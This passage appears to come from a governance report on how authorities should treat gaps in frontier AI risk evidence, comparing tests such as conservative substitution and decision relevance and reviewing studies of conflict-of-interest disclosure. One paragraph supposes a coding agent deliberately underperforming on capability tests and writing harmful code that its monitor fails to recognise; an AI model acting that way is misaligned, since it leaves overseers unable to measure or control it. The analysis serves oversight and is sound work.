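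80 × 8 × 0.15 × $400,000 = $38.4 million a year

This is more than five times the best estimate, although all four factors are unlikely to be that high unless they rise together.

However, the argument for precaution requires only a large enough chance of serious harm, not proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly argues that when harm could be irreversible, a lack of scientific consensus should not delay prevention, and weak evidence is a reason to look for more. To limit the compounding of cautious assumptions, the developer can apply caution once, to the final result, for instance by using the level of damage that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

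The problem is harder when no safeguard matches the worse value. If a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the only matching precaution may be to keep them private.

### Decision relevance

An authority can accept a gap if no plausible value of the missing input would change the decision. In the cyberattack example, the gap in the number of attackers would be acceptable on its own, but the gap in the success rate would not, because its plausible range includes 11%, the value at which the decision would change. This reasoning holds only if the range contains the true value, the developer has also varied the inputs together, and $10 million is the right limit.

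Developers can also design safeguards so that the missing value matters less. In the worked case about the coding agent, the model might deliberately underperform on tests, so the size of the error in its measured capability is unknown. The safety argument therefore relies on physical safeguards and on monitoring the code the agent actually writes, both of which are meant to work at any level of capability. The physical safeguards may well do so, but the monitoring is less certain to, because a more capable agent might write harmful code that the monitor does not recognise.

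A gap can be acceptable by this test even when the risk is not. If the damage exceeded $10 million at every plausible success rate, the exact rate would not change the decision, and the developer should not release the model.

Whoever sets the range can determine the result of this test. A developer eager to release could call 5% to 10% plausible and leave out the two specialists who disagree. An authority can have someone without a stake set the range, or require the developer to test any alternative with an equally sound basis. Neither measure would correct a mistake that all the experts share. The authority should also accept the gap only for the decision in question, and review it again if, for example, the developer later wants to publish the weights.

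### Three hard cases

Some common gaps are difficult under any of these tests. Where necessary, the table applies the tests from Barnett and Thiergart and from Mougan and colleagues beyond their original scope.

| Test | Public problems standing in for classified weapons knowledge | A model stronger than the longest available tasks | An attack frequency estimated by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
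| Justify or halt | Halt unless a reviewer with security clearance confirms the comparison | Halt | Halt until there is a better-supported estimate |
| Proportionality | Require a comparison by a body with classified access | Require longer tasks if the results would arrive in time | Require estimates from human experts |
| Conservative substitution | Assume the model has the knowledge, and restrict related requests | Assume the model has reached the next threshold | Assume a higher frequency |
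| Decision relevance | Accept if the same safeguards would apply either way | Reject if the threshold is inside the plausible range | Accept only if a much higher frequency would not change the decision |

In the first case, the developer claims that its model cannot help design a weapon because the model fails public problems that are supposedly no harder than the classified ones. A reviewer with clearance could check that comparison without publishing it. But the capabilities of the most advanced attackers are also classified, and Barnett and Thiergart note that public information reveals little about them, so the developer cannot easily show that its testers got as much out of the model as a hostile state could. Testing on more public problems would not help much to establish either the comparison of difficulty or the skill of the testers relative to such a state.

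The gap may still not matter for some decisions. If the company would block detailed weapons requests whatever the comparison showed, and the blocking works, it could offer the model on its own servers without resolving the question. It could not publish the weights on that basis, because users could then remove the blocking.

In the second case, suppose the developer has to stop if its model can complete tasks that take a person 167 hours, about a working month. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, so the missing measurement could change the decision for a model like Sol. Barnett and Thiergart would reject a claim that the model is below the threshold, because they think tests can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

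Longer tasks would provide better evidence. If three people paid $100 an hour are enough to time each task, a 167-hour task costs about $50,000 and a set of 40 costs about $2 million. A large developer could afford this, but each task would take at least a month of full-time work, and by then the developer might have a newer model. Conservative substitution is also difficult because the scale has no upper end, and so no obvious worst value. In practice, the developer could assume that the model has reached the next threshold for which it has defined safeguards.

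In the third case, a language model estimates that each criminal group makes six attempts a year, the figure in the cyberattack example. SaferAI found that a language model's estimates of quantities could be 70% lower than human experts' estimates. An error of that size would mean 20 attempts and $24 million of damage, so the authority should not accept the gap. If the estimate were two attempts, the same correction would give 6.7, below the switching value of 8.3. The authority could then accept the gap if the other inputs were sound, although 70% is only the largest error in one study. When the estimate is six, the authority could reasonably require a panel of specialists, since a panel costs little compared with developing a frontier model and does not interfere with the model itself.

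### Where the tests disagree

The tests' results differ most for the model that is too capable for the longest tasks to measure. Development stops under "justify or halt" but continues with stronger safeguards under conservative substitution. Under proportionality, the authority might not require longer tasks if they would take too long to be useful.

One reason is that the consequences of missing evidence fall on different people under each test. Under a halt, they fall on the developer and on everyone who would have benefited from the model. Under conservative substitution, they fall largely on users, who face restrictions they may not need. Proportionality leaves some of the risk with the public, because an authority stops asking for evidence when producing it becomes too burdensome. Decision relevance appears to burden nobody, but if the plausible range is too narrow, the public again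 bears the risk.

The tests also address different questions, so an authority could combine them. It could use decision relevance to find the gaps that matter, then require proportionate evidence about them. Until the authority had that evidence, the developer would assume the worse value and apply matching safeguards, or halt if none existed. The authority would still need a limit on acceptable risk, which none of the four tests provides.

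### Can disclosure make matters worse?

All of these tests assume that disclosure leads to better decisions. One objection is that developers will publish long lists of caveats that look responsible and change nothing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this as "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of safety without improving safety. Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as evidence of good testing.

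Even a clear warning may not help readers ignore a bad number. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were warned only that the source might be trying to influence them, while others were also told in which direction. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. A reader who sees "$7.2 million" may be similarly influenced, even after reading that the success rate is uncertain.

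Disclosing a gap may also harm the developer. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 participants, in which people trusted honest advisers less after learning of a conflict of interest, even when they could see that the advice was good. The effect weakened when participants learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) warns that people may treat a risk documented by an AI developer as a sign of negligence, which could create legal liability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that keeping outside assessments private might make developers more willing to host them, but the public could then not judge the findings or press for changes. Requiring every developer to disclose the same inputs would at least stop the less candid ones from looking safer.

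Disclosure can increase trust if readers take it as a sign of honesty. In an experiment in *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015), people discounted conflicted advice more when they also learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict.

The third concern is that disclosure gives people licence to exaggerate. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with 147 students, randomly assigned to be advisers or estimators. Over six rounds, estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion.

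In one group, advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
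| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset this, and their errors were significantly larger than when the conflict was hidden. Their average guess was close to the true average only because high and low errors cancelled out. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, and exaggerated more because they expected those people to discount the advice.

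One weakness of the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice could happen to be closer to the truth. Cain reports a second experiment, with 261 participants and local house prices, that gave people better information. Advisers again exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, suggesting $255,394 on average, compared with $236,137 when it was hidden.

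Other studies disagree. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports that deception and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers risked a bad reputation or sanctions, or had professional norms to follow, but argues that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy), which reports another coin-jar experiment, found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect.

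These results apply only partly to AI reports. The students' advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, while a developer that discloses an unmeasured input reveals a weakness in its evidence. The estimators could not tell how far to correct the advice, but a range and a switching value give readers of an AI report some guidance on how far to correct its results. AI developers also write for experts, who can sometimes repeat a test, and for authorities that can impose fines.

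The concern is strongest for assumed values, because a developer can defend almost any choice within a wide range. If seven specialists give estimates from 5% to 15%, the developer could publish them all and still pick a favourable one. An authority could limit this by requiring the developer to choose how to combine the estimates before seeing them, much as Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial in advance.
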